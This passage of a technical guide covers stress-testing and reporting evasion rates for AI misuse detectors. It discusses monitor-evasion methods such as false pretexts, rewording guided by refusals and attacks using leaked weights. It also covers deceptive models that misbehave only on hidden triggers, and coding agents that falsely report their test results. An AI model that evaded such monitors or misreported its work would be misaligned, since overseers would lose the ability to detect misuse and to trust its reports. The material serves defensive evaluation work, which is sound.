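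The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are debatable for these text attacks. The researchers called the misspellings unrealistic partly because a proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful ones, compared with 7.3% for TextFooler. But the cyber probe's attacker can type misspellings as easily as synonyms, and misspellings would be a realistic attack on a service that doesn't correct spelling. Synonym attacks may be unrealistic where people check the text, as Dyrmishi concludes in *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (2024). Under this reference's definition of realism, the text results support the claim that training on one kind of attack transfers poorly to another more strongly than the claim that unrealistic examples are worse.

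The botnet results are much more encouraging for training on unrealistic examples. None of the PGD examples satisfied the constraints on real traffic, such as the rule that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Yet training on them was as effective as training on FENCE examples, probably because both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, and moved the data in nearly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between their changes was 0.88 for Neris, 0.97 for Rbot and 0.90 for Virut.

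However, only the Neris detector started from complete failure. The Rbot detector already caught 84.9% of the attacks, and it was a poor detector on ordinary traffic, with an AUROC of about 0.64. The researchers used AUROC to check that training hadn't harmed the detectors, and it hardly changed after PGD training. But AUROC doesn't measure false alarms at the detectors' actual thresholds, so these may have increased. The researchers also tested only one realistic attack, and another might exploit a different feature.

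For malware, training on PGD examples had almost no effect. The researchers also tried MoEvA2, an attack that had to obey written constraints on the features. All of its examples satisfied those constraints, but training on them left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly lower than with no attack training. The attack was also slow, taking 36 seconds per example. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

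The unrealistic malware examples, made with PGD, differed from AIMED's realistic ones in both direction and size. The average cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.39. To compare sizes, Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each attack moved a program by the distance from the original program to the nearest harmless one that the classifier recognized. This ratio averaged 42.26 for AIMED and about 0.02 for PGD, so PGD's examples stayed very close to the original malware, while AIMED's ended up much farther from it than the nearest harmless program.

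PGD may have failed partly because the malware classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradients for PGD to follow. The researchers therefore made the PGD examples against a separate neural network, and training on examples that fool one classifier may do little to make another more robust. This can't be the whole explanation, because MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients and also failed.

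Simonetto and colleagues cite this research as suggesting that attacks on features can assess robustness effectively and with much less computation, provided that they obey the constraints. But the experiments tested whether such attacks make good training data, not whether they measure robustness well. The malware result is also a reason for caution, because MoEvA2's examples obeyed every written constraint and still differed greatly from AIMED's.

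Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number of unrealistic examples doesn't help, no larger number will, but their experiments tried only four times as many, which is too few to support such a strong claim. It is still sensible for a developer to train on a small batch and test the detector against realistic attacks before making more. For the cyber probe, the developer could also compare how activation edits and real rewordings move the activations. A high cosine similarity between the two shifts is some reason to expect that training on the edits will help, but measuring it requires real rewordings, so the edits can't replace them entirely.

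### Situations that the evaluator cannot create

The case for stress tests is strongest when the evaluator can't run a realistic test. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses a model that behaves well in training but intends to do something else later. Such a model would look for evidence that training is over. It could simply wait for a particular date, or it could misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but an evaluator can't write the input that would trigger the misbehavior.

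Ordinary testing is also weak against failures that are merely rare. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in $n$ tests and then handles $m$ cases in use. If both come from the same distribution, and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in use is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests, there is still about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next million cases. A company that handles far more cases than it can test therefore needs a way to look for failures that random sampling won't produce.

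Relaxed adversarial training, which Paul Christiano proposed, makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation instead of writing the input. For example, the adversary can propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then uses tools for inspecting the model's internals to estimate how likely the model is to misbehave in that situation, and training penalizes the model based on that estimate.

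Hubinger weights each description by how likely it is to come true. For any description $\alpha$,

$$P(\text{misbehavior}) \;\ge\; P(\alpha)\, P(\text{misbehavior} \mid \alpha)$$

and he uses the largest such product as an approximation of the total. Suppose 1% of a coding agent's tasks produce test logs too long for it to read, and in 30% of those it makes a false claim that the test-claim probe misses. Then the probe misses false claims in at least 0.3% of all tasks. If no task ever produces such a log, the product is zero, however badly the probe would do.

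To infer from a failed stress test that a detector will fail in use, we also need $P(\alpha)$, the probability that the failing situation occurs. If a user is attacking the detector, we can't estimate $P(\alpha)$ from how often the situation occurred in past traffic, because the user can create it on purpose.

Activation edits can relax the problem in a similar way. An evaluator might not know how to convince a coding agent that nobody will ever check its tests. But the evaluator can measure how the agent's activations change when it reads statements that nobody will check them, add a stronger version of that change while the agent works, and see whether the agent makes more false claims. If it does, the evaluator has a reason to look for real situations with the same effect, even though no user could make the edit.

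Christiano set two conditions for a useful relaxation. It should be easy for the adversary to find a situation in which the model misbehaves, if one exists, but still easy enough for a good model never to misbehave. The second condition excludes descriptions that assume the result, such as "inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". Unlimited activation edits also fail this condition, because they defeat every linear probe, however good.

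Relaxed adversarial training has major difficulties of its own. The overseer has to judge correctly how the model would behave on inputs that the overseer can't produce, and a deceptive model might fool the tools used to inspect it. Hubinger's post analyzes these difficulties only in theory.

### Altering models to predict attacks on prompts

Che and colleagues provide experimental evidence for a related idea. They borrow a principle from safety engineering, that a critical system should withstand more than anyone expects it to face. For example, engineers design buildings to hold several times their intended load.

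The comparison with buildings is imperfect because a detector that withstands one large perturbation may still fail against a smaller one in another direction, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. The principle therefore works for AI only if the extreme test includes the ordinary attacks or reliably predicts how well they would do. Che and colleagues tested whether the success of extreme attacks predicts the success of ordinary ones.

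Researchers trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to forget biology that could help someone do harm. They used eight methods and saved a model at eight stages of training for each, then added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights, and measured the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

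The most effective attacks fine-tuned the model for at most 16 steps. The better of two such attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute supplied and most of the team couldn't see. For these models, fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of what a prompt could achieve.

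A cautious estimate can still be a poor guide to which model is safer. Here are the results for two of the forgetting methods:

| Method | Accuracy with no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |

RMU looks better than rerouting if the attacker can alter the model, but worse if the attacker can only write prompts. A developer who offers the model only through a chat service and chooses by the last column would pick RMU, even though it did worse against prompts.

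Altering the models also modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the researchers could include attacks on activations or weights. Most of these attacks correlated with the team's own prompt attacks. Correlations with the Institute's attack were weaker, and Che and colleagues name only pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text as still clearly correlated with it. They don't name activation edits, the kind of attack most relevant to probes.

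They repeated the experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompt attacks, but the success of one was not clearly correlated with the success of the other. The success of attacks that altered the models did correlate well with that of a commercial attack that uses several messages. With only nine models, neither correlation result is very reliable.

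The 64 forgetful models all derive from a single original, and different stages of the same training method aren't independent evidence. The experiments also measured what a model would reveal, not whether a detector would flag it. So although fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of how well attacks work on those models, activation edits may not do the same for the cyber probe. A developer could test this by training 20 versions of the probe, measuring the shortest edit that removes each one's flags, and comparing the results with evasion rates under realistic text attacks. If the versions that need longer edits also resist text attacks better, the developer could screen new versions with edits, which take less work, and run the text attacks only on the best ones.

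Such a comparison needs a common scale, because an edit of length 1.5 may be large in one layer and trivial in another. The measure that Dyrmishi and colleagues used for malware would work here too, with the edit's length expressed as a percentage of the distance to the nearest harmless conversation. If that distance is 50 units, an edit of length 1.5 covers 3% of it.

The evaluator also has to check that the system is still useful. One unlearning method, TAR, resisted alteration much better than the others, with an accuracy of only 36% after the best attack. But the model's score on a test of written answers had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often struggled to produce fluent text. Similarly, a detector that flags every conversation will pass any stress test, so the result is only meaningful alongside the false positive rate.

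Stress tests can also help evaluators find realistic attacks. In the botnet experiments, PGD produced impossible traffic in about an eighth of the time that FENCE needed, but the feature it changed most, the bytes sent from port 443, was also the one that FENCE exploited. Someone who had run only PGD would have known to examine that feature. An evaluator of the cyber probe could find the direction in which activation edits lower the score fastest, then look through ordinary conversations for text that moves the activations the same way. If code comments do so, the evaluator could then put a real request for help with a cyberattack into code comments, send it through the live service's interface, and see whether the probe misses it and the chatbot still helps.

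## Reporting results so that readers see the threat model

An evaluator who runs both realistic attacks and stress tests on one detector may get evasion rates ranging from a few percent to 100%, and each rate can be correct for the adversary tested. If the evaluator publishes only one rate without naming the adversary, readers can't tell whether it applies to a student with a free account or a thief with the model's weights. Narisetty and colleagues observe that disagreements about how well a defense works are often disagreements about the threat model.

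### What to state beside each evasion rate

The template below lists the information a reader needs to interpret an evasion rate. The right-hand column contains invented entries for one attack on the cyber probe.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Its version and what it should catch | Version 3; requests for help breaking into a network without permission |
| Adversary | Who attacks, and what for | Ordinary user who wants to get into one company's network |
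| Realism grade | The grade, its evidence and its date | Feasible as of October 2026; testers carried out the attack through the public interface |
| Action space | Every change the attacker may make | Any text in the user's own messages, up to 8,000 tokens |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the detector and sees of its output | Knows that a probe exists; sees only refusals |
| Budget | Queries, computation, money and time | 100 prompts per request and two hours of a tester's time |
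| Validity check | Who decides whether the misbehavior survived, and how | Two specialists, who can't see the score, judge whether the answer would help |
| Threshold | How and when the evaluator chose it | Set on separate traffic before the first attack |
| False positive rate | The rate at that threshold, and on what traffic | 0.1%, or 20 of 20,000 harmless conversations from the live service |
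| Sample size | The number of independent valid cases | 200 requests, each about a different target |
| Result | Misses, evasion rate and interval | 44 missed; 22%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 28% |
| Untested cases | What this adversary could do that the test left out | Other languages, attached files, conversations of several messages |

People tend to skip the first item because a detector's purpose seems obvious. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that testers should prioritize clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles. The specification directly affects the evasion rate. When a probe lets through a student's question about a practice hacking exercise, that counts as a miss if the company forbids all help with hacking, but is correct if the company forbids only help with unauthorized break-ins.

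The list of untested cases could be endless, so it should include only things the named adversary could easily do. If that adversary is an ordinary user and the detector was tested only in English, the list should include other languages, such as Finnish, but not activation edits, which an ordinary user couldn't easily make.

The template also works for the test-claim probe, with some changes. The adversary is a particular version of the coding agent, under a named pressure such as training on the probe's score. Its budget is the amount of that training. The evaluator should also give separate results for false reports the agent wrote unprompted and those it was told to write.

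### An invented report for the cyber probe

A short report on the cyber probe might look like this. All the numbers are invented. Each row uses 200 valid requests, the same threshold and the same false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Adversary and knowledge | Grade | Budget per request | Missed | Evasion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary user, unaware of the probe | No perturbation | 1 prompt | 8 | 4% | 2% to 8% |
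| False contest pretext | Ordinary user, unaware of the probe | Documented | 1 prompt | 14 | 7% | 4% to 11% |
| Rewording guided by refusals | Ordinary user who knows there is a probe | Feasible | 100 prompts | 44 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Search on leaked copies of the chatbot and probe | Thief with an account | Conditional on leaked weights | 1 live prompt, $500 of computing | 122 | 61% | 54% to 67% |
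| Unlimited activation edits | None known | Stress test | No limit | 200 | 100% | None needed |

The last row has no interval because unlimited edits defeat any linear probe, whatever the sample.

Someone who wants a single figure might take the mean of the five rates:

$$\frac{4 + 7 + 22 + 61 + 100}{5} = 38.8\%$$

The mean success rate of 38.8% does not describe any adversary in the table. It is far too high for an ordinary user and far too low for the thief. It also depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluator ran. Leaving out the stress test lowers it to 23.5%, even though the probe is the same.

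A weighted mean can be meaningful if the weights are real frequencies. Suppose the company's records show that 80% of harmful requests arrive unmodified, 15% use the contest pretext and 5% come from people who keep rewording. The probe would then miss about 5.4% of harmful requests, which helps the company estimate how many attacks get through now. This figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, and the weights will change as attackers learn that rewording works better than the pretext.

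A company deciding whether to offer the chatbot to the public should look at the 22%, which is the highest rate for an attacker without special access. Its security team should compare the 22% with the 61%, because the difference shows how much the probe depends on the weights staying secret. Neither can learn anything about attackers from the stress test, so its result belongs in a separate table where readers won't mistake it for a forecast.

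If a press release or summary has room for only one result, the evaluator could write, "An ordinary user who tried up to 100 wordings got past the probe on 22% of requests." This is longer than "the probe is 78% robust", but it tells readers who the attacker was and how many attempts they were allowed.

### Sampling error

An evasion rate from 200 requests is an estimate, and another 200 would give a slightly different one. If the probe missed a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent cases, a good 95% interval is

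$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This is the Wilson interval. For 44 misses in 200 tests, it runs from about 17% to 28%. A simpler formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives nearly the same answer here, but with no misses it gives an interval from 0 to 0, even though 200 tests can't prove that a detector never misses.

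With zero misses, it is easier to ask how high the true rate $p$ could be before a clean result became surprising. The chance of seeing no misses in 200 cases is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

So "no attack succeeded in 200 attempts" is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to 1.5%. A handy approximation is $3/n$.

By the same approximation, an evaluator needs about 3,000 harmless conversations without a single flag to support a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, and more if any are flagged. A test on 200 harmless conversations can't support that claim, even if it produces no flags.

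Small samples can still settle important questions. In the earlier example, the test-claim probe missed 18 of 40 real false reports and 25 of 500 staged ones. The interval for the miss rate on real reports is wide, from 31% to 60%, but even its lower end is well above the 5% measured on staged reports.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the evaluator had made the 200 cases by rewriting 20 requests ten times each. If the probe misses one version of a request, it will probably miss others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same request, the 200 cases contain about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval for an evasion rate of 22% widens to roughly 12% to 38%. The evaluator should therefore report the number of different requests as well as the number of prompts.

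An interval around a reported rate shows how much the rate might change if the evaluator tested more requests of the same type with the same attack method. It doesn't account for attacks the evaluator didn't think of, and a better method could push the rate far outside the interval.

### Rates per prompt and per request

The budget column matters because a low rate per attempt can still mean that an attacker usually succeeds. If each prompt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the probe, the chance that at least one of 100 does is

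$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

"The probe catches 99% of attack prompts" and "an attacker with 100 prompts succeeds 63% of the time" can describe the same probe and the same test.

Attempts are rarely independent, though, so evaluators shouldn't rely on the formula when they can measure the result. For the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned earlier, the 4.7% success rate for one attempt implies 99% for a hundred under the formula, but the measured rate was 63.0%.

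One likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If half of all requests have a 2% chance of success per prompt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 prompts succeed on only 43% of requests, because extra prompts don't help with the impossible half. Kramár and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated the effect of repeated attempts on their monitor. They calculated each request's success rate from 20 runs and applied the formula to each rate before adding up the results.

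### Curves of evasion against budget

Evaluators can plot the evasion rate against the attacker's budget instead of choosing a single budget. These plots are called security evaluation curves, and the idea goes back to Biggio, Fumera and Roli's *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017). They wanted designers of spam filters, intrusion detectors and biometric systems to measure, before deployment, how much performance degrades under attacks that might occur in use.

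A curve can change which detector looks better. In this invented example, probe A is the one in the report above:

| Prompts per request | Probe A misses | Probe B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 10% |
| 10 | 12% | 13% |
| 100 | 22% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 20% |

An evaluator who stopped at ten prompts would recommend A, and one who continued to 1,000 would recommend B. The right choice depends on how many prompts real attackers try. If the company suspends accounts after a few flagged prompts and new accounts are expensive, A may be better. Otherwise B is better, because A's curve is still rising steeply.

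Each curve describes a single threshold. If the company changes the threshold, the evaluator needs a second curve labelled with the new false positive rate.

Each curve also needs a unit that fits its attacker. The number of prompts works for an ordinary user, but the thief tests mostly on his own copy, so his curve should show computing cost.

Readers can also use a curve in the other direction, to find the effort an attacker needs for a given chance of success. For a 20% chance, an attacker needs 1,000 prompts on probe B but fewer than 100 on probe A. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, starts from an estimate like this. In it, a hypothetical developer has a red team, a group hired to attack the system, estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then feeds the estimate into a quantitative model of how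 much the AI assistant would help people do harm, and an evasion rate without a budget would be no use for this.

### Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini probes

The January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues is a good example because it reports separate results for nine kinds of test case. It also combines them into a single test error, which was 2.64% for the probe the team selected for further experiments.

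The table shows the results for that probe design at two settings. Hard negatives are harmless questions about security that resemble attacks.

| Test cases | Error | Main setting | Earlier setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary long prompts | Flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short hard negatives | Flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Hard negatives over several messages | Flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
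| Short attacks | Missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Attacks over several messages | Missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Adaptive rewrites | Missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |
| Test error | Weighted average | 2.64% | 0.88% |

The two settings use different rules for choosing the threshold. In the main setting, the team chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set that shared no prompts with the training or test data. Wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt had a weight of 50, missing an attack 5, and flagging a hard negative 2. These weights reflect that real attacks are rare and that false flags annoy ordinary users. The validation set contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the team did not tune the threshold to the jailbreaks or rewrites.

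Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They changed the weight once, after it led to very high miss rates, and published both sets of results. Changing a rule after seeing its effects can bias a study, but publishing both versions lets readers judge the effect. The two sets of results can differ in the probe as well as the threshold, because the team trained each design 100 times and used the same weighted error to decide which version to keep.

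Under the earlier setting, the probe did worse on every kind of attack, yet its test error was 0.88% rather than 2.64%. A reader who compared only the test errors would conclude that the earlier probe was more accurate. Most of the difference is because the earlier setting gives missed attacks less weight in the test error.

### Where the 2.64% comes from

The published formula takes a weighted average of the error rates. Applying it to all nine rates in the main column gives about 4.2%, which doesn't match the printed figure. Appendix K of the study discusses the change of weights but doesn't explain the difference.

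We get much closer by first averaging the rates within three groups. The five miss rates average 16.55%, the two rates for hard negatives average 9.10%, and the two for ordinary prompts average 0.97%. Then

$$\frac{5 \times 16.55 + 2 \times 9.10 + 50 \times 0.97}{5 + 2 + 50} \approx 2.6\%$$

The same calculation reproduces the test errors for two Gemini models that the team used as prompted judges. With the earlier weights, it also gives the probe's 0.88%. Kramár and colleagues don't describe this grouping, but they probably used it.

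If so, adaptive rewrites carry 1/57 of the weight in the test error. If a probe missed all of them instead of 42.46%, its test error would rise by only one percentage point, to about 3.6%. A probe that never flagged anything would have a test error of 8.8%. Under the earlier weights, its test error would be 1.9%, which is lower than that of five of the 15 classifiers in that comparison.

The test error is still a reasonable measure for the team's purpose, which is to compare probe designs on a single scale, and a service that handles mostly harmless traffic has good reason to care about false alarms. But it is not an evasion rate, and someone who quoted 2.64% as the chance of getting past the probe would be wrong by a factor of 16 for the rewrites. The paper acknowledges that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

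Picking the probe with the lowest miss rate on rewrites would be just as misleading. One design missed only 3.94% of them but flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts, too many for any service to use it at that threshold.

### How the team checked the rewrites

Kramár and colleagues checked that a request rewritten as a story was still an attack. They gave the original request to a version of Gemini without safety training and used its harmful answer as a baseline. A language model then compared the baseline with the ordinary Gemini's answer to the rewritten request. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and the answer was at least as harmful as the baseline, so an attacker couldn't succeed by making the request milder.

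The team also found a flaw in an early version of the check, which counted a missing answer as a success. They were using a program called AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for writing attacks, and it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. After the team noticed, they counted missing answers as failures. Evaluators who describe a validity check should therefore say how it treats a missing answer.

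The check's effect on the 42.46% is less clear. The appendix lists 918 short attacks and 431 rewrites in the test data. But 8.58% can't be a share of 918, since 78 misses would be 8.50% and 79 would be 8.61%. It matches 37 out of 431, and 42.46% matches 183 out of 431. The team apparently tested the probe on 431 attacks and one rewrite of each. In that case they don't seem to have discarded any rewrites, and a reader can't tell how they counted the ones that failed the check. If failed rewrites counted as misses, the true evasion rate could be lower than 42.46%. If they counted as caught, 42.46% is the share of all attempted rewrites that passed the check and evaded the probe, and the rate among valid rewrites could be higher.

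Sampling error is a smaller problem, since 183 out of 431 has a confidence interval of about 38% to 47%. Other groups were much smaller. The list of sample sizes omits the hard negatives, but every rate printed for the multi-message ones is a multiple of 1 in 61, which suggests that there were 61 conversations. The 11.48% would then be seven of them, with an interval of about 6% to 22%. The count of 17,108 known-jailbreak cases overstates the amount of independent data, because the team made them by applying a list of jailbreaks to fewer than a thousand requests.

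Kramár and colleagues show 95% intervals for the test error and explain that the intervals for probes and language models measure different things. A probe's interval shows how much the result might change if they trained another 100 versions and picked the best. The interval for a language model used as a judge shows how much the result might change with different test cases. Both appear on the same graph, so a reader who skips the explanation could compare them as if they measured the same thing.

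Of the items in the template, the budget and knowledge behind the rewrites are the hardest to establish. Each request was rewritten only once, so 42.46% is the result of one attempt per request, and an attacker who tried several would probably do better. But AlphaEvolve had already tuned the instructions for writing the rewrites, using a measure of success that included getting past the monitor. In a separate experiment, this tuning raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. An ordinary user can ask a language model to turn a request into a story, so this type of change is feasible. The tuned version is better graded as conditional on the attacker finding out which attempts the monitor missed.

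### Guidance from the British and American governments

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer who wants to show that its protections against misuse are good enough. The developer

1. states what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the threat actors and any assumptions;
2. describes the safeguards it plans to use;
3. gathers evidence that they work, such as attacks by a red team, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks;
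4. plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may appear;
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why.

The AI Security Institute recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess it. It publishes a template of questions for developers alongside its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

These principles are broader than the template above, which describes a single evasion rate. A developer could use several completed templates as evidence in step 3. Step 4 also includes a date for the next test, which a list of test results lacks. If the cyber probe's report includes the phrase "feasible as of October 2026", it could also include the company's plan to repeat the test every three months and whenever it changes the chatbot.

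The principles are about misuse by users, so they don't cover an agent that makes false claims about its own work. They also exclude the security measures that protect a model from theft. An evaluator whose result assumes leaked weights therefore needs evidence from elsewhere about how likely a leak is, and should cite its source.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a standard vocabulary for attacks. It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last three correspond closely to the adversary, action space and knowledge in the template, so evaluators can use NIST's terms there.

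Detectors fit a little awkwardly into the NIST scheme, which separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as chatbots. The cyber probe is a classifier attached to a chatbot. An attacker has to both get past the probe, which is "evasion" under predictive AI, and get harmful help from the chatbot, which is a "misuse violation" under generative AI. A report should state which of the two its success rate measures.

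NIST's guidance is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk, because NIST considers that too dependent on the application. A company can't use the guidance's vocabulary to decide whether 22% is too high. Under the British process, the developer also makes that decision, but is asked to justify it in writing so that others can criticize the reasoning.

### What to withhold

A detailed report can help attackers as well as readers. Anyone could copy a working prompt from it. Less obviously, attackers could use a list of untested languages to decide where to look for weaknesses, and a gang that knows how many flagged prompts lead to a suspension could work out how to divide its attempts among accounts.

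Readers rarely need the details that help attackers most. To interpret the 22% for the cyber probe, they need to know that the attacker reworded requests up to 100 times with refusals as the only feedback, but not which 44 sets of wording worked. Kramár and colleagues similarly described how they produced the rewrites and published the miss rates, but didn't release the tuned instructions.

For a report like the one on the cyber probe, a reasonable division would be:

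| Publish | Share only with the developer and trusted reviewers |
|---|---|
| Type of change, such as a false pretext | Prompts that worked |
| False positive rate at the threshold | The threshold's exact value and the scores of individual prompts |
| That the attacker had the probe's parameters | The parameters themselves |
| Number of prompts and total cost | How many flags lead to a suspension |
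| Broad categories of untested cases | Specific weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed |

Untested categories are the most debatable entry to publish. If nobody has tested the probe in Finnish, a Finnish company that relies on it may not realize that the results don't apply to its users unless the report lists the gap. Listing it may prompt someone to try Finnish, but trying another language is easy, and attackers will probably think of it anyway. If the evaluator suspects a serious weakness, it makes sense to tell the developer first and publish the category after a fixed delay.

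An attack that works on a live service should be reported quickly. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers should be able to report a jailbreak to the developer quickly and safely, and that policymakers, users and the public should learn of it once disclosure is safe. It says outsiders often have no way to make such a report. According to the article, a single alleged jailbreak, limited to cyberattacks, led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only days after its launch.

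Some evaluators keep their methods secret to prevent manipulation. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the British institute would keep the details of its methodology confidential for this reason and publish only selected results. A developer who knew the exact test prompts could train a detector to catch those and little else. The institute's principles also allow a developer to post a redacted version of its justification.

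A developer can use secrecy to hide a weak test as easily as a dangerous prompt. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating what the report leaves out and who has seen the full version. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld prompts, a short string computed from the files that doesn't reveal their contents. If a dispute arises, a reviewer can recompute the hash to check that the test set hasn't changed.

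The items in the reporting template are almost always safe to publish. An attacker learns very little from the sample size, the false positive rate or how specialists judged the answers. If a developer withholds them on security grounds, readers have good reason to doubt the evasion rate.
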